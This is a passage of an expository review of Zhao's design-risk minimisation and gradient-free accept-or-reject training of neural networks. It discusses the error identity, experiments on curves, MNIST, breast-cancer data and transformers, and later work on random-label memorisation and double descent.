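E = √( (1/n) · Σᵢ ‖Πᵢ − Π̄‖² )

where ‖·‖² can be read as the squared difference averaged over inputs. Zhao usually trained 500 machines at each setting.

The procedure selects a setting rather than a particular machine. All machines trained at the same setting have the same expected performance, so Zhao considers it misleading to train several and report only the best test score, which may depend heavily on luck.

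For curves, the design risk can be calculated without labels beyond the training set, by running 500 machines on unlabelled inputs and comparing their outputs. For classification, Zhao replaces the output with the machine's accuracy on a test set, so the design risk becomes the standard deviation of the 500 accuracies. This is a much weaker measure of agreement, because two machines that are each right on 90% of images have no spread in accuracy but disagree on 20% of the images if they fail on different ones.

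For classification, the 2016 paper also changes the selection rule, making average test accuracy the main criterion. The change was needed because the spread of the digit networks kept falling after their accuracy had begun to drop. If the design risk is acceptably low, Zhao takes the setting with the highest average accuracy. Otherwise, the search continues towards lower design risk, even if accuracy falls somewhat. The rule has no definition of "acceptable".

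### What the spread leaves out

Zhao argued for design-risk minimisation in 2016 on the grounds that each trained machine fluctuates randomly around the true function g. If so, the fluctuations cancel when many machines are averaged, so the average Π̄ equals g and the spread around it equals the error. The setting with the least spread therefore also has the least error.

The calculation can be done without assuming that the fluctuations centre on the truth. The algebra that split expected error into bias and variance also works for a fixed training set, with the average taken over random starts:

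(1/n) · Σᵢ ‖Πᵢ − g‖² = E² + ‖Π̄ − g‖²

The mean squared error is the squared design risk plus the squared distance of the average machine from the truth. Krogh and Vedelsby used the same identity to study groups of networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*.

Suppose that the right output for some input is 1.5 and three machines return 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9. Their average is 1.0. The squared deviations from it are 0.01, 0 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.0067, so the design risk is 0.08. The squared errors are 0.16, 0.25 and 0.36, with a mean of 0.2567, so the root-mean-square error is 0.51. The identity holds, as 0.0067 + 0.5² = 0.2567. The machines agree closely, but their root-mean-square error is about six times the design risk.

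Suppose that under a second setting the machines return 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8. Their average is exactly right, and the design risk and the error are both 0.24. DRM would choose the first setting, although its error is twice as large.

The identity implies that the error can never be smaller than the design risk, so a large spread means that the typical machine is inaccurate. A small spread alone does not show that the machines are accurate, because networks with a strong common bias compute similar functions and agree even on inputs far from the training data. Krogh and Vedelsby pointed this out for their measure of disagreement.

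A deterministic method has a design risk of zero even if its predictions are wrong. Zhao's requirement that every machine fit the training data rules out a machine that doesn't use the data, but not a function that memorises the training images and outputs 0 for every other image. That function gives the same result on every run, but classifies only about one new digit in ten correctly.

### The average machine as the best available

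Zhao dealt with part of this objection in 2017 by dropping the assumption that the average machine equals the true function. Zhao instead expects the average to approach that function as the number of training examples grows, and concedes that for a finite set "the convergence cannot be guaranteed in principle". Even then, Zhao argues, the average should be the best approximation available for the given data, activation function and network size, because it is free of random fluctuations. If noise has distorted the data, the machines will converge on a distorted curve, which Zhao regards as the proper target of learning from those data.

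This is true for a single setting. By the identity, the average machine's squared error is never larger than the mean of its component machines' squared errors. Some individual machines may have smaller errors, such as the one that returned 1.1 in the example, but nobody can identify them without knowing the true value.

DRM, however, compares different settings, and the average machine changes from one to the next. Choosing the setting with the smallest spread gives the smallest error only if the average machine's distance from the truth stays about the same across settings or falls along with the spread. The training data don't show whether this condition holds. In one of Zhao's curve-fitting tests, on a fifth-degree polynomial, averaging 500 machines left the error at 0.0029, so almost none of the error came from the spread.

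The principle also has a more favourable reading. Suppose that the true function lies within the chosen ranges, and that the random starts lead to a wide selection of all the functions that fit the data. If these functions give nearly the same output for a new input, the true value must be close to that output. Their agreement is evidence because the machines could have given different outputs. The argument needs both assumptions. Ranges that are too tight exclude the true function, and a search that always ends in the same small part of the permitted functions will produce agreement for reasons unrelated to the data.

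The 2016 paper acknowledges that DRM has no rigorous proof and says the same of SRM and Occam's razor when the sample is finite. This comparison is fair but incomplete, because SRM has a proven upper bound on the true risk and DRM has no equivalent.

### The same problem in clustering

Statisticians have studied a similar idea for clustering, the task of sorting unlabelled points into groups. A popular way to choose the number of groups is to cluster several samples from the same source and pick the number that gives the most similar results across them. This method varies the samples, whereas Zhao varies only the random start.

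von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, describes a case in which this fails. The data form three clusters, two of them close together. An ideal version of the K-means algorithm, which always finds the best grouping by its own criterion, is told to look for two clusters. With a reasonable amount of data it merges the close pair every time. The result is perfectly stable, and the number of clusters is wrong. If the three clusters are equally far apart, no merger is clearly better than the others, the result changes from sample to sample, and instability does reveal the mistake. Stability in this example depends on whether the data are symmetric.

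Von Luxburg accepts that completely unstable solutions should be discarded, but doubts that the most stable of several stable solutions is always the best. She also warns that instability tends to rise with the number of clusters, even in data with no clusters. Some researchers correct for this by dividing the measured instability by the instability on structureless data. Zhao's procedure has no such correction, even though tighter ranges could reduce the spread whether or not they suit the problem.

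### Joint machines

Zhao also averages the outputs of the machines trained at one setting to form a joint machine. Its squared error is ‖Π̄ − g‖², because averaging removes the E² term from the error identity. Averaging reduces the error only from 0.51 to 0.50 in the first numerical example, but to zero in the second.

So the spread between members does not add to a joint machine's error, and the setting should bring the average as close to the truth as possible, even if the members vary more. Krogh and Vedelsby went further and wanted networks to disagree, provided that their individual errors did not grow. Zhao's experiments fit this view, as the best margin for a joint machine was smaller than the best margin for a single machine and left more spread between the members. According to Zhao, looser limits let the machines pick up more features of the examples, and averaging then removes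 the extra noise.

Sollich and Krogh, in *Learning with ensembles*, analysed a model in which this can be calculated. The machines are linear, and the true function is linear with noise added to the training outputs. Training uses weight decay, and random noise of strength T makes each run end at a different solution, much as random starts do for Zhao. Take as many examples as parameters, a data-noise variance of 0.2 and T = 0.2. Their formula then gives these squared errors, on a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1:

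| Weight decay | Squared spread | Error of the average machine | Error of a single machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 1.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

A single machine performs best with a weight decay of about 0.67. The average of many machines performs best at 0.2, where the squared spread is more than twice as large as at 0.67. The spread keeps falling as the weight decay rises, so choosing by spread alone would favour ever stronger weight decay, until the machines always output zero. Zhao's rule that every machine must fit the training data would stop the search well before that point, so in this model the fitting requirement matters as much as the spread.

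A joint machine is guaranteed to be no worse than its average member on squared error, but not on accuracy. If six machines out of ten give an image the same wrong label and the other four are right, a majority vote is wrong, while a machine picked at random is right 40% of the time. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) extended the error identity to several other losses, including the cross-entropy loss common in classification. But the 0-or-1 loss has no such additive split, and the effect of disagreement on it depends on the labels. The identity therefore does not support Zhao's use of the spread in test accuracy.

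### Comparison with structural-risk minimisation

Zhao's weight ranges form the nested classes that SRM requires, much like the limits on total weight size that Vapnik proposed. The number of hidden neurons also gives nested classes when the activation function is tanh, because a neuron with β = 0 contributes nothing. With the Gaussian activation, such a neuron still adds a constant of +1 or −1 to each output, so the nesting is only approximate.

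The effect of the margin d depends on the loss function. Under one of Zhao's two main loss functions, outputs only have to exceed d, so any network that meets a wide margin also meets a narrower one. The other pushes every output towards exactly +d or −d, so networks that satisfy it for d = 100 do not satisfy it for d = 30.

DRM thus searches through much the same candidates as SRM and differs mainly in how it chooses between them.

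| | SRM | DRM |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement within each class | Lowest training error | Training loss below a fixed threshold |
| Quantity to minimise | Training error plus a capacity penalty | Spread between repeated runs |
| Relation to the true error | Upper bound, with high probability | Lower bound on the typical machine's error (for squared error) |
| Effect of the search method | None on the penalty | Changes the spread |

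DRM holds the training loss at about the same level for every class, so training error does not affect which class it chooses. If several classes all fit the data perfectly, SRM chooses the smallest, while DRM may choose a larger one if its machines agree more closely with one another. DRM can therefore favour a wide network.

The dependence on the search method helps DRM describe real training, because the spread reflects only the functions the search reaches.

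Guyon and colleagues chose the strength of weight decay for a linear digit classifier in two ways, by minimising the guaranteed risk and by minimising the error on 600 test images, and both gave the same value. They recommended the guaranteed risk because a test set used to choose a setting no longer gives an independent estimate of the error. The design risk of a fitted curve also avoids this problem, but Zhao calculates the design risk of a classifier from test accuracy, so the problem arises again in Zhao's digit experiments.

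### Limited weights and wide networks

In the 2026 paper, Zhao gives a more general argument for limiting the weights. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a difference between two inputs. A layer of weights connecting m neurons to n neurons, with no weight larger than c, can stretch a difference by at most c√(mn), because this is the largest possible square root of the sum of the squared weights. Multiplying over the layers gives

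Lip(f) ≤ ∏ₗ L_φ cₗ √(nₗ nₗ₋₁)

where nₗ is the number of neurons in layer l, cₗ is the limit on its weights and L_φ is the steepest slope of the activation function, which is 1 for a rectified linear unit. Unlike the second-derivative formula, this bound makes sense for rectified linear units, whose second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink.

The bound has one factor for the weights into a hidden layer and another for the weights out of it. Each factor grows as the square root of the layer's width, so their product grows in proportion to the width. With d inputs, K outputs and one hidden layer of H rectified linear units, the bound is c₁c₂H√(dK). For digit images and a limit of 0.1 on every weight, it is about 230 at 256 hidden neurons and about 1,800 at 2,048. Test accuracy in Zhao's experiments was highest at 2,048 neurons for rectified linear units and at 4,096 for the Gaussian,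 where the guarantee was many times looser than for the narrowest network.

The bound is a worst case. If the weights were independent and random, the contributions of different hidden neurons would partly cancel, and the typical sensitivity would still grow, but only roughly as the square root of H. To keep the bound constant, the limits on both layers would have to shrink in proportion to 1/√H.

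A wider margin can offset the growth in worst-case sensitivity. In the 2017 digit experiments, networks with 3,000 hidden neurons had three times the worst-case sensitivity of those with 1,000. Zhao compared them at margins of 100 and 30 respectively, so the bound relative to the margin was nearly the same for both. Limits on the weights can therefore explain why the wider networks need not do worse, but not why they did better. That depends on which of the permitted functions the search finds.

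## Experiments with large networks trained by accept-or-reject search

In 2016 and 2017 Zhao checked two expectations behind design-risk minimisation (DRM) on small tasks. The first, that the setting where repeated runs agree best also has the lowest error, held for simple curves but not for handwritten digits. The second, that a network with far more parameters than training examples can still predict well, held in every test. In 2026 Zhao trained deeper and wider networks with the same search, but did not measure how much repeated runs differed.

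### Curves through 10 or 20 points

For curve fitting, Zhao used networks with one input, one output and a single hidden layer of Gaussian neurons. The training points lay exactly on one of three curves: one period of a sine wave, sin(x)/x between −10 and 10, or the polynomial (63x⁵ − 70x³ + 15x)/8 between −1 and 1. (Zhao calls this a Hermite polynomial, but it is the Legendre polynomial of degree 5.) Each run ended when the root-mean-square error on the training points fell below 0.0001. Zhao trained 500 machines at each value of c_β, the limit on the stretching coefficients.

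A network with 1,000 hidden neurons has 3,000 adjustable parameters, or 300 for each of 10 points. The table gives the typical distance from the true curve.

| Curve and number of points | 100 neurons | 1,000 neurons | Average of 500 machines with 100 neurons | Spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine, 10 | 0.00045 | 0.00013 | 0.000053 | 0.00032 |
| sin(x)/x, 10 | 0.0045 | 0.0026 | 0.0024 | 0.015 |
| Polynomial, 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.082 |
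| Sine, 20 | 0.00013 | 0.00012 | 0.000010 | 0.000015 |
| sin(x)/x, 20 | 0.00012 | 0.00011 | 0.000036 | 0.0011 |
| Polynomial, 20 | 0.0029 | 0.0010 | 0.0029 | 0.013 |

The wider network was more accurate in all six cases, by a factor of 3.5 at most. With 20 points on the sine or sin(x)/x, networks of both sizes were close to the stopping threshold of 0.0001 and had little room to improve. The spline, a standard smooth curve through all the points, was more accurate than the wider network only on the sine with 20 points.

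The polynomial experiment led Zhao to prefer design risk to input-output sensitivity as a guide. With 20 points, the error was smallest (0.0029) at c_β = 0.48, and the design risk was smallest at about the same value. The average second derivative was smallest at c_β = 1.0, where the error was 0.014. The least sensitive networks bent less than the polynomial, so they could not follow it. In a real problem, nobody knows how much the true curve bends, so they can't tell when the sensitivity has fallen too far.

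The design risk led to the right setting here but was a poor estimate of the error. Since averaging the machines hardly reduced the error, the design risk was at most about 0.0008, roughly a quarter of the error.

Zhao also fitted 100 noisy points from sin(x)/x, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2. The design risk was again smallest near the setting with the smallest error, although two machines from that setting gave nearly the same wrong curve. Zhao stopped the search after a fixed number of trials to keep the machines from fitting the noise, so the curve experiments do not show what happens when a large network fits noisy data exactly.

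The choice of activation function mattered much more than the width. With neurons that compute z⁶ and 10 points from the polynomial, the error fell from 0.025 to 0.00011, and to about 0.000001 when Zhao tightened the stopping threshold. The error was so small because a sum of such neurons is a polynomial in x of degree 6 or less, which has seven coefficients however many neurons there are, even though the network has hundreds of parameters. Ten points are more than enough to fix seven coefficients, so any such network that fits the points must be close to the true curve. The same neurons failed on sin(x)/x, where even the training error stayed at 0.10 or above, because no polynomial of degree 6 follows that curve.

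### Six hundred handwritten digits

Zhao trained networks on 600 MNIST images, keeping the margin d fixed and lowering c_β step by step. Accuracy rose quickly, peaked at c_β of about 0.005, and then fell. At the peak, accuracy averaged 89.3% for networks with 1,000 hidden neurons and 90.1% for those with 3,000, and the design risk was about 0.2 and 0.1 percentage points respectively. Each average covers 500 runs, so luck in the random starts cannot explain the accuracy gap between the two widths.

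Still, changing how the pixels were preprocessed affected accuracy almost as much as tripling the width did. In the 2016 version of the experiment, Zhao subtracted 100 from every pixel value before scaling it and got 88.8% and 89.5%. The subtraction moved the accuracy by 0.5 or 0.6 points. Every run also used the same 600 images, so the design risk does not include the variation from using a different 600.

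Choosing c_β by design risk alone would have led to a worse setting, because the design risk kept falling as c_β went below 0.005. The same thing happened when Zhao fixed c_β at 0.005 and widened the margin for the networks with 3,000 neurons. Accuracy peaked at a margin of about 120 and then fell, while the design risk kept falling.

Another result goes against choosing by low spread, at least for joint machines. Zhao replaced the Gaussian with z⁷, whose second derivative is unbounded. Single machines with this activation did badly, but the average of 500 of them was more accurate than the average of 500 Gaussian machines, and its accuracy hardly depended on the margin.

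### Noisy copies and shifted copies

Zhao explains the digits by arguing that real handwriting does not vary at random. To test this, Zhao made two artificial test sets from the 600 training images. One had 6,000 images, ten copies of each original with random noise added to every pixel (standard deviation 80 on a scale of 0 to 255). The other had 4,800 images, eight copies of each original, each shifted two pixels in a different direction.

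On the noisy copies, accuracy kept rising as the margin grew. On the shifted copies, it peaked at about the same margin as on the real test set and then fell. This supports Zhao's explanation, but the noisy copies are an easy case for the theory. Each one is a training image plus a disturbance, so a wider margin helps almost by construction. Recognising new digits from other writers depends on what the network does further from the training images.

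*A Global Algorithm for Training Multilayer Neural Networks* describes an earlier experiment, in which Zhao and Jin used a forerunner of the method to train a network on 2,400 random patterns. Each pattern was a string of 1,000 values of +1 or −1, and half were assigned to each of two categories. The assignment was arbitrary, so there was no rule to learn, and generalisation could be measured only by testing whether the network kept its answer when some of the 1,000 values changed. The network had about a million weights, all +1 or −1, and tolerated more changes than one trained by backpropagation. Part of the advantage came from an extra condition that kept the sums at the hidden neurons large. A simpler version without this condition trained in about an hour on a personal computer, compared with about six hours for backpropagation.

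The shifted copies led to the same margin as the real test set, and Zhao pointed out that they could replace the test set for choosing it. Zhao could then have kept the test images for a final, independent measurement, but the reported accuracies come from settings that Zhao compared on those images.

### Breast-cancer cases

The Wisconsin breast-cancer data describe 699 patients by nine features seen under a microscope, with each case labelled benign or malignant. Zhao trained on the first two-thirds and tested on the remaining 233, so each misclassified patient adds about 0.4 percentage points to the test error rate.

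| Hidden neurons | Best average accuracy of single machines | Average mistakes among 233 patients | Margins at which the joint machine made no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 99.0% | 2.3 | 4 to 8 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 1.6 | 4 to 22 |

These networks used tanh neurons, which Zhao had predicted would suit medical measurements. On average, the larger network classified less than one more patient correctly than the smaller one. Zhao compares the results with an earlier record of 97.5%, which would mean about six mistakes in a test of this size. A machine with a true error rate of 1.3% would make no mistakes in 233 cases about one time in twenty, so even a perfect score is weaker evidence than it sounds. Zhao also looked at the test results at every margin, so the machines with perfect scores were not fixed in advance.

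At a margin of 2, the single machines ranged widely, from about 92% to 100%. The machine at 92% made about 19 mistakes on the same patients on whom the one at 100% made none, and chance alone is very unlikely to produce a difference that big between two equally good machines. Zhao argues that the machine at 92% is not necessarily worse, because both have the same expected performance. That is true before anyone tests them, and the argument is sound for small differences, where the best of 500 scores may depend a lot on luck.

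### Older records and a missing comparison

The networks improved with more training images. A joint machine reached about 97% accuracy with 6,000 images and 98.8% with all 60,000, using 6,000 hidden neurons. Zhao compares its 1.2% error with 1.5% for a backpropagation network, 1.4% for support vector machines and 1.25% for a network with more layers.

The comparison favours Zhao's method because the other figures come from papers published in 1998 and 2002. Zhao's figure is also for an average of ten networks, at a margin compared with others on the test set. Its lead over the 1.25% result is five images in 10,000. Zhao recommends the method mainly for small training sets.

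Zhao did not, however, train a network of the same size on the same 600 images by gradient descent. Without that comparison, we cannot tell whether the 90% accuracy comes from the limits on the weights, the accept-or-reject search, or some property of wide networks that appears under any training method.

### Copying other systems

In *Copy the dynamics using a learning machine*, Zhao (2017) used the same kind of network to imitate systems without building their equations into it. One was the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions are chaotic, so that tiny differences in the starting point grow rapidly. Zhao trained a network with 3,000 hidden neurons, and so about 15,000 adjustable parameters, on 100 examples, each giving a starting point and the system's position a short time later, for a total of 300 target numbers. The network then followed the true path closely for about 6.5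 time units. Zhao found that the Lorenz equations with one coefficient changed from 28 to 28.02 do equally well.

In another experiment, Zhao trained a network with 1,000 tanh neurons on all 60,000 digits, fed it random black-and-white patterns and recorded its outputs. He then trained a second network, with 3,000 Gaussian neurons, only on those patterns and outputs. With enough patterns, the second network recognised the digits the first had learned, although it had seen no digits in training. This is a favourable case, because the target function came from a network of similar design, and the larger network could probably approximate it well.

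Zhao (2020), in *Inferring Global Dynamics Using a Learning Machine*, again used 3,000 hidden neurons and trained the network on a recorded Lorenz signal. As the training loss fell, the network's own motion changed from a simple repeating cycle to cycles of twice the length, and then to chaos. The Lorenz system goes through similar stages when one of its coefficients changes. So the search found simpler behaviour first, and more complicated behaviour only as it fitted the data more closely. With many choices of weight range, the network reproduced only part of the sequence.

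### Deep networks on a graphics processor

Until 2026, Zhao's search had trained mainly shallow networks on ordinary processors. In *Beyond Backpropagation*, Zhao moved it to graphics processors (GPUs) and trained on all 60,000 digits. Each hidden layer had 256 neurons. Each trial changed one weight by at most 0.01, and no weight could exceed 0.1 in size. The depths in the table count the input and output layers, so the 5-layer network has three hidden layers.

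| Layers | Parameters | Test accuracy, rectified linear units | Test accuracy, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 335,000 | 98.30% | 98.23% |
| 8 | 532,000 | 98.11% | 98.53% |
| 11 | 730,000 | 97.83% | 98.10% |
| 21 | 1,390,000 | 96.95% | 97.34% |

For the 5-layer network, backpropagation with Adam, a popular form of gradient descent, scored about 98.19% with rectified linear units and 97.6% with Gaussian neurons. The search therefore led by 11 test images with rectified linear units, which is less than the chance variation in a test of 10,000 images. Its lead with Gaussian neurons was larger. Zhao argues that this activation causes problems for gradients, which a search without gradients avoids.

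The backpropagation baseline is weak. Zhao computed every gradient on the full training set and reports updating each parameter only 100 times, whereas practitioners usually make many thousands of updates on small batches of images. The timing also looks unreliable. Zhao reports 23 minutes for the backpropagation run, but 100 forward and backward passes through this network take about 6 trillion multiplications, which a modern GPU can do in seconds. The backpropagation program was probably slow, so the reported speed ratio of about six to one understates the advantage of gradients. Zhao's stated aim was to show that the search is feasible, and the evidence for that is good, since networks with up to 19 hidden layers reached high accuracy without gradients.

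These experiments provide little evidence about DRM. Zhao limited the size of the weights but did not train repeated machines at each setting or calculate their spread. In the 21-layer network, the limit probably did little to keep the weights small, because they started small and the search was short. The starting weights were at most 0.02 in size, so a weight needed at least nine accepted changes to reach the limit of 0.1. Zhao counted fewer than 0.5 accepted changes per parameter, so fewer than one weight in eighteen can have reached the limit, and at least half never moved from their starting values.

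### Very wide networks with one hidden layer

A single hidden layer suits the search particularly well because a trial takes about the same time at any width. Zhao trained networks with 256 to 16,384 hidden neurons, and 20 million trials took about 38 minutes for each. The widest network took less than 5% longer than the narrowest.

Accuracy was highest at 2,048 neurons for rectified linear units (98.50%) and at 4,096 for Gaussian neurons (98.77%). These networks had roughly 1.6 and 3.3 million parameters for 60,000 training images. By the counting rule of one parameter per image per output, a network needs about 755 hidden neurons to fit the full training set, so both were well above that size. The single Gaussian network of 2026 nearly matched the accuracy of the joint machine of 2017.

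Accuracy may have fallen slightly beyond the peaks because the widest networks needed more training or different settings, rather than because they overfitted. Zhao gave all widths the same number of trials, which is about 100 per parameter at 256 neurons but only 1.5 at 16,384. The step size and the Gaussian coefficient were also the same for all widths.

### Pruning to about 1,100 weights

The search can also train a network purely by deleting weights. Zhao started with random weights in a 5-layer network, tried setting them to zero one at a time, and kept each deletion that did not raise the loss. Networks with 256, 512 or 1,024 neurons per hidden layer still reached 100% training accuracy, with slightly lower test accuracy than under the ordinary search. About a third, a half and two-thirds of their weights remained, respectively.

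To see how far the deletions could go, Zhao mixed them with ordinary random changes and judged each trial on half of the training images. This made the loss fluctuate more, so more deletions were accepted. One network kept about 4% of its weights and had a test accuracy of 97.83%, down from a peak of 98.18%. Another, with layer normalisation (which rescales the signals in each layer), shrank from 334,336 weights to about 1,097. Its accuracy peaked at 98.17% and ended above 95.5%. Most of the surviving input weights were attached to the middle of the image, where the digits appear.

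The small network that Whitelam and colleagues trained by random search had 13,002 parameters and reached about 95% accuracy. Zhao's pruned network was about as accurate with a twelfth as many weights, though it started with many more. Starting with more weights seems to have helped the search find a good solution, even though that solution needed very few of them.

This result bears on capacity because the description-length bound stays below 1 for descriptions shorter than about 2.9 bits per training example. Recording a surviving weight takes 32 bits for its value and 19 for its position, so 1,097 weights need about 56,000 bits, or 0.9 bits per training image. The biases and normalisation constants would add to this, and the guarantee would be poor in any case, but the calculation shows how a network with hundreds of thousands of parameters can compute a function with a short description.

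### Transformers and a small language model

Zhao also trained transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A three-layer transformer exceeded 97% accuracy on MNIST, but 150 rounds of 10,000 trials took about 48 hours on one GPU. Zhao trained another three-layer model to predict the next character of Shakespeare's plays from the previous 64. After 48 hours, its loss was 1.65 on the training text and 1.77 on held-out text. Guessing evenly among the 65 possible characters would give a loss of 4.17. The model predicted the next character correctly 47% of the time on held-out text. The text it generated had speakers' names and line breaks in the right places, but many invented words.

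The gap of 0.12 between the two losses is small, but the model's dimensions imply only about 160,000 parameters, and the text has about a million characters, so the result doesn't show that a very large network can avoid overfitting. Zhao gives no result for the same model trained with gradients, so the experiment shows that the search can train a transformer but not how good the result is.

### Tests by other researchers

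Other groups have worked on the general vector machine, Zhao's name for the 2016 network, mostly on practical problems with little data. Yong, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A novel Monte Carlo-based neural network model for electricity load forecasting*, predicted electricity demand in Queensland, Australia, more accurately with it than with a backpropagation network. In a separate comparison of load forecasts, Yong found that the general vector machine also beat a support vector machine and a standard statistical method for time series, and that a combination of all four models did best. These comparisons do not test whether the setting with the least spread is best.

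Yong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Derivative-Based Acceleration of General Vector Machine*, addressed the main complaint about the original search, its slowness compared with gradient descent. They shortened training by adding derivatives to the search. Their version fitted functions faster than some gradient-based methods.

Whitelam and colleagues provide the most thorough outside test of the search itself, although their version changes all the parameters at once. When they widened a network from about a hundred parameters to about a million, the acceptance rate at a given loss fell only about tenfold. Many people expect a search like this to break down at that size, because a random change to a million numbers seems unlikely to help. The acceptance rate fell much more sharply as the loss became small.

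Accept-or-reject search is harder when some neurons have many more inputs than others, because a step size that suits one part of the network is too large or too small for another. Whitelam and colleagues therefore adapted the step size to each neuron and shifted the proposed steps in the direction of recently accepted ones. This version trained networks 128 layers deep to reproduce a simple step function, while Adam stopped learning above 32 layers. It also trained a simple recurrent network, which reads an image one pixel at a time, to tell 0s from 1s with 99.8% accuracy, a task on which both gradient methods failed. Gradients become too small or too large to use in these cases. With standard changes to the architecture, Adam could also train the deep networks.

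The adaptive search and gradient descent both reached about 99.2% accuracy on MNIST with ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million parameters, but gradient descent got there faster. Whitelam and colleagues also ran the basic search 30 times with the same settings on their small network, and the test accuracies varied by about one percentage point. They saw this variation as an opportunity to select the best networks and continue from those. Zhao considers this practice misleading when the networks are chosen by test score.

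## Experiments that fit random labels and grow the network past the data

Other researchers reported as early as the 1990s, long before Zhao, that large networks could predict well. From 2016, researchers studied this directly with two kinds of experiment. In one, they replaced the training labels with random ones to find out how much a network could memorise. In the other, they trained larger and larger networks, going far past the size at which a network can just fit its data.

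### Reports from the 1990s

Caruana and colleagues found that oversized networks usually did little harm if training stopped early. Wang, Venkatesh and Judd had reported something similar in *Optimal Stopping and Effective Machine Complexity in Learning*. Once a network was large enough to learn its examples, its size made little difference to the best performance it reached during training. They explained this by defining an effective size. For a machine with fixed features and adjustable output weights, the effective size after t steps of gradient descent is

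d(t) = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − ελᵢ)ᵗ]²

where ε is the step size and λᵢ measures how much the data vary along the i-th direction in feature space. Each term starts at 0 and climbs to 1, quickly for directions with a lot of variation and slowly for the others. A large machine stopped early therefore behaves like a smaller one. Their analysis assumes more examples than parameters, so it does not cover a network that fits every example exactly.

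In a 1995 note, the statistician Leo Breiman asked, "Why don't heavily parameterized neural networks overfit the data?" Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, recalls that the same puzzle arose with boosting, which builds a classifier out of many simple ones, each correcting the errors of those before it. Adding more simple classifiers often did not cause the expected overfitting. One explanation was that the extra classifiers widened the margin, though not everyone accepted it.

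Some researchers had even seen test error fall, rise and fall again, a pattern now called double descent. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to a 1989 experiment by Vallet and others, in which linear classifiers learned from artificial data. Opper and others soon proved a version of it for a special case, and Duin later found it on real data by varying the number of features. In these studies the error peaked where the number of examples equalled the number of parameters. Linear support vector machines showed no peak, so the peak depends on how a method chooses among the functions that fit the data.

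### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of ten kinds of object. They then gave every training image a random label and trained the same networks again with the same settings. The table shows the results of training without weight decay or altered copies of the images.

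| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

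With true labels, all four networks reached at least 99.8% accuracy on the training set. By the rule of one parameter per image per output, fitting this set takes about 500,000 parameters, and each network had at least twice that many. With random labels, test accuracy was about 10%, the level of chance, because the labels were unrelated to the images.

Random labels slowed training by only a small factor. Zhang and colleagues also shuffled the pixels of images or replaced them with random noise. The networks fitted these images too, and began to do so sooner than with real images that had random labels. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

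The gap between the Inception network's training and test accuracy was 14 points with true labels and 90 points with random ones, although the architecture, images and training settings were the same. Any bound calculated only from these three things must therefore be the same for both sets of labels, and it is valid for the random labels only if it is at least 90 points. Such a bound cannot explain a gap of 14 points. This applies to bounds based on the VC dimension of the whole class, and to those based on how well the class can match random labels, which the experiment comes close to measuring directly.

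Zhang and colleagues extended the argument to uniform stability, a measure of how much a training method's output can change when one example is replaced. It is defined over every possible labelling, so it also has the same value for true and random labels.

They also proved that a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units and 2n + d parameters can produce any outputs on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The proof projects the inputs onto a line so that they fall at n different positions. It places one hidden neuron's threshold just before each position, so the first input activates one neuron, the second activates two, and so on. Setting the output weights one at a time then gives each input its required value.

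The argument does not rule out bounds that depend on the labels, for example through the margin or the weights of the trained network. Belkin notes that margin bounds can still be useful for a network with no training errors if the true labels contain little noise. When Zhang and colleagues added weight decay, the small AlexNet could not fit the random labels, although the Inception network could. With true labels, weight decay and randomly cropped images together raised test accuracy by about three points for Inception and five for AlexNet, so these methods helped but were not the main reason the networks predicted well.

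The ability to memorise is not peculiar to gradient descent, since Zhao and Jin's network had learned its arbitrarily labelled patterns by random search.

### Test error that falls twice

Belkin and colleagues plotted the full curve of test error against size for several kinds of model. The simplest, random Fourier features, was a network with one hidden layer whose input weights stay at their random starting values, so only the output weights are fitted. They trained it on 10,000 MNIST images with increasing numbers of features. When many sets of output weights fitted the data, they chose the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

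As features were added, test error fell and then rose, following the classical U-shape. It peaked at 10,000 features, where the network had just enough features to fit the data and its predictions were no better than guessing. With more features the error fell again, below the bottom of the U, and was lowest for a machine equivalent to infinitely many features.

The size of the output weights followed the same pattern, peaking at 10,000 features. Belkin and colleagues illustrated the reason by fitting random rectified linear units to ten data points with a single input variable. The scaled size of the weights was about 695 with 40 units and 159 with 4,000, and the 4,000-unit curve was visibly smoother. A larger class of functions contains more that fit the data, so the one with the smallest weights can be smoother.

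They found a similar curve when they trained all the weights of a network with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images. The peak was near 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden neurons. By the same rule, the peak for Zhao's 600 images would be at about eight. The networks with 1,000 and 3,000 neurons were more than a hundred times wider than that, and the small gain from 1,000 to 3,000 fits the far end of the second descent.

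Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, question how much the smoothness explanation achieves. Structural-risk minimisation has a theorem linking a small class of functions to a small generalisation gap, but no such theorem comes from calling one fitted function "simple" because its weights are small. The explanation therefore assumes that the true function is smooth in the same sense. That may well be right for images, but it is an assumption about the world, much like the common prior knowledge in Zhao's argument.

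### Width, training time and sample size

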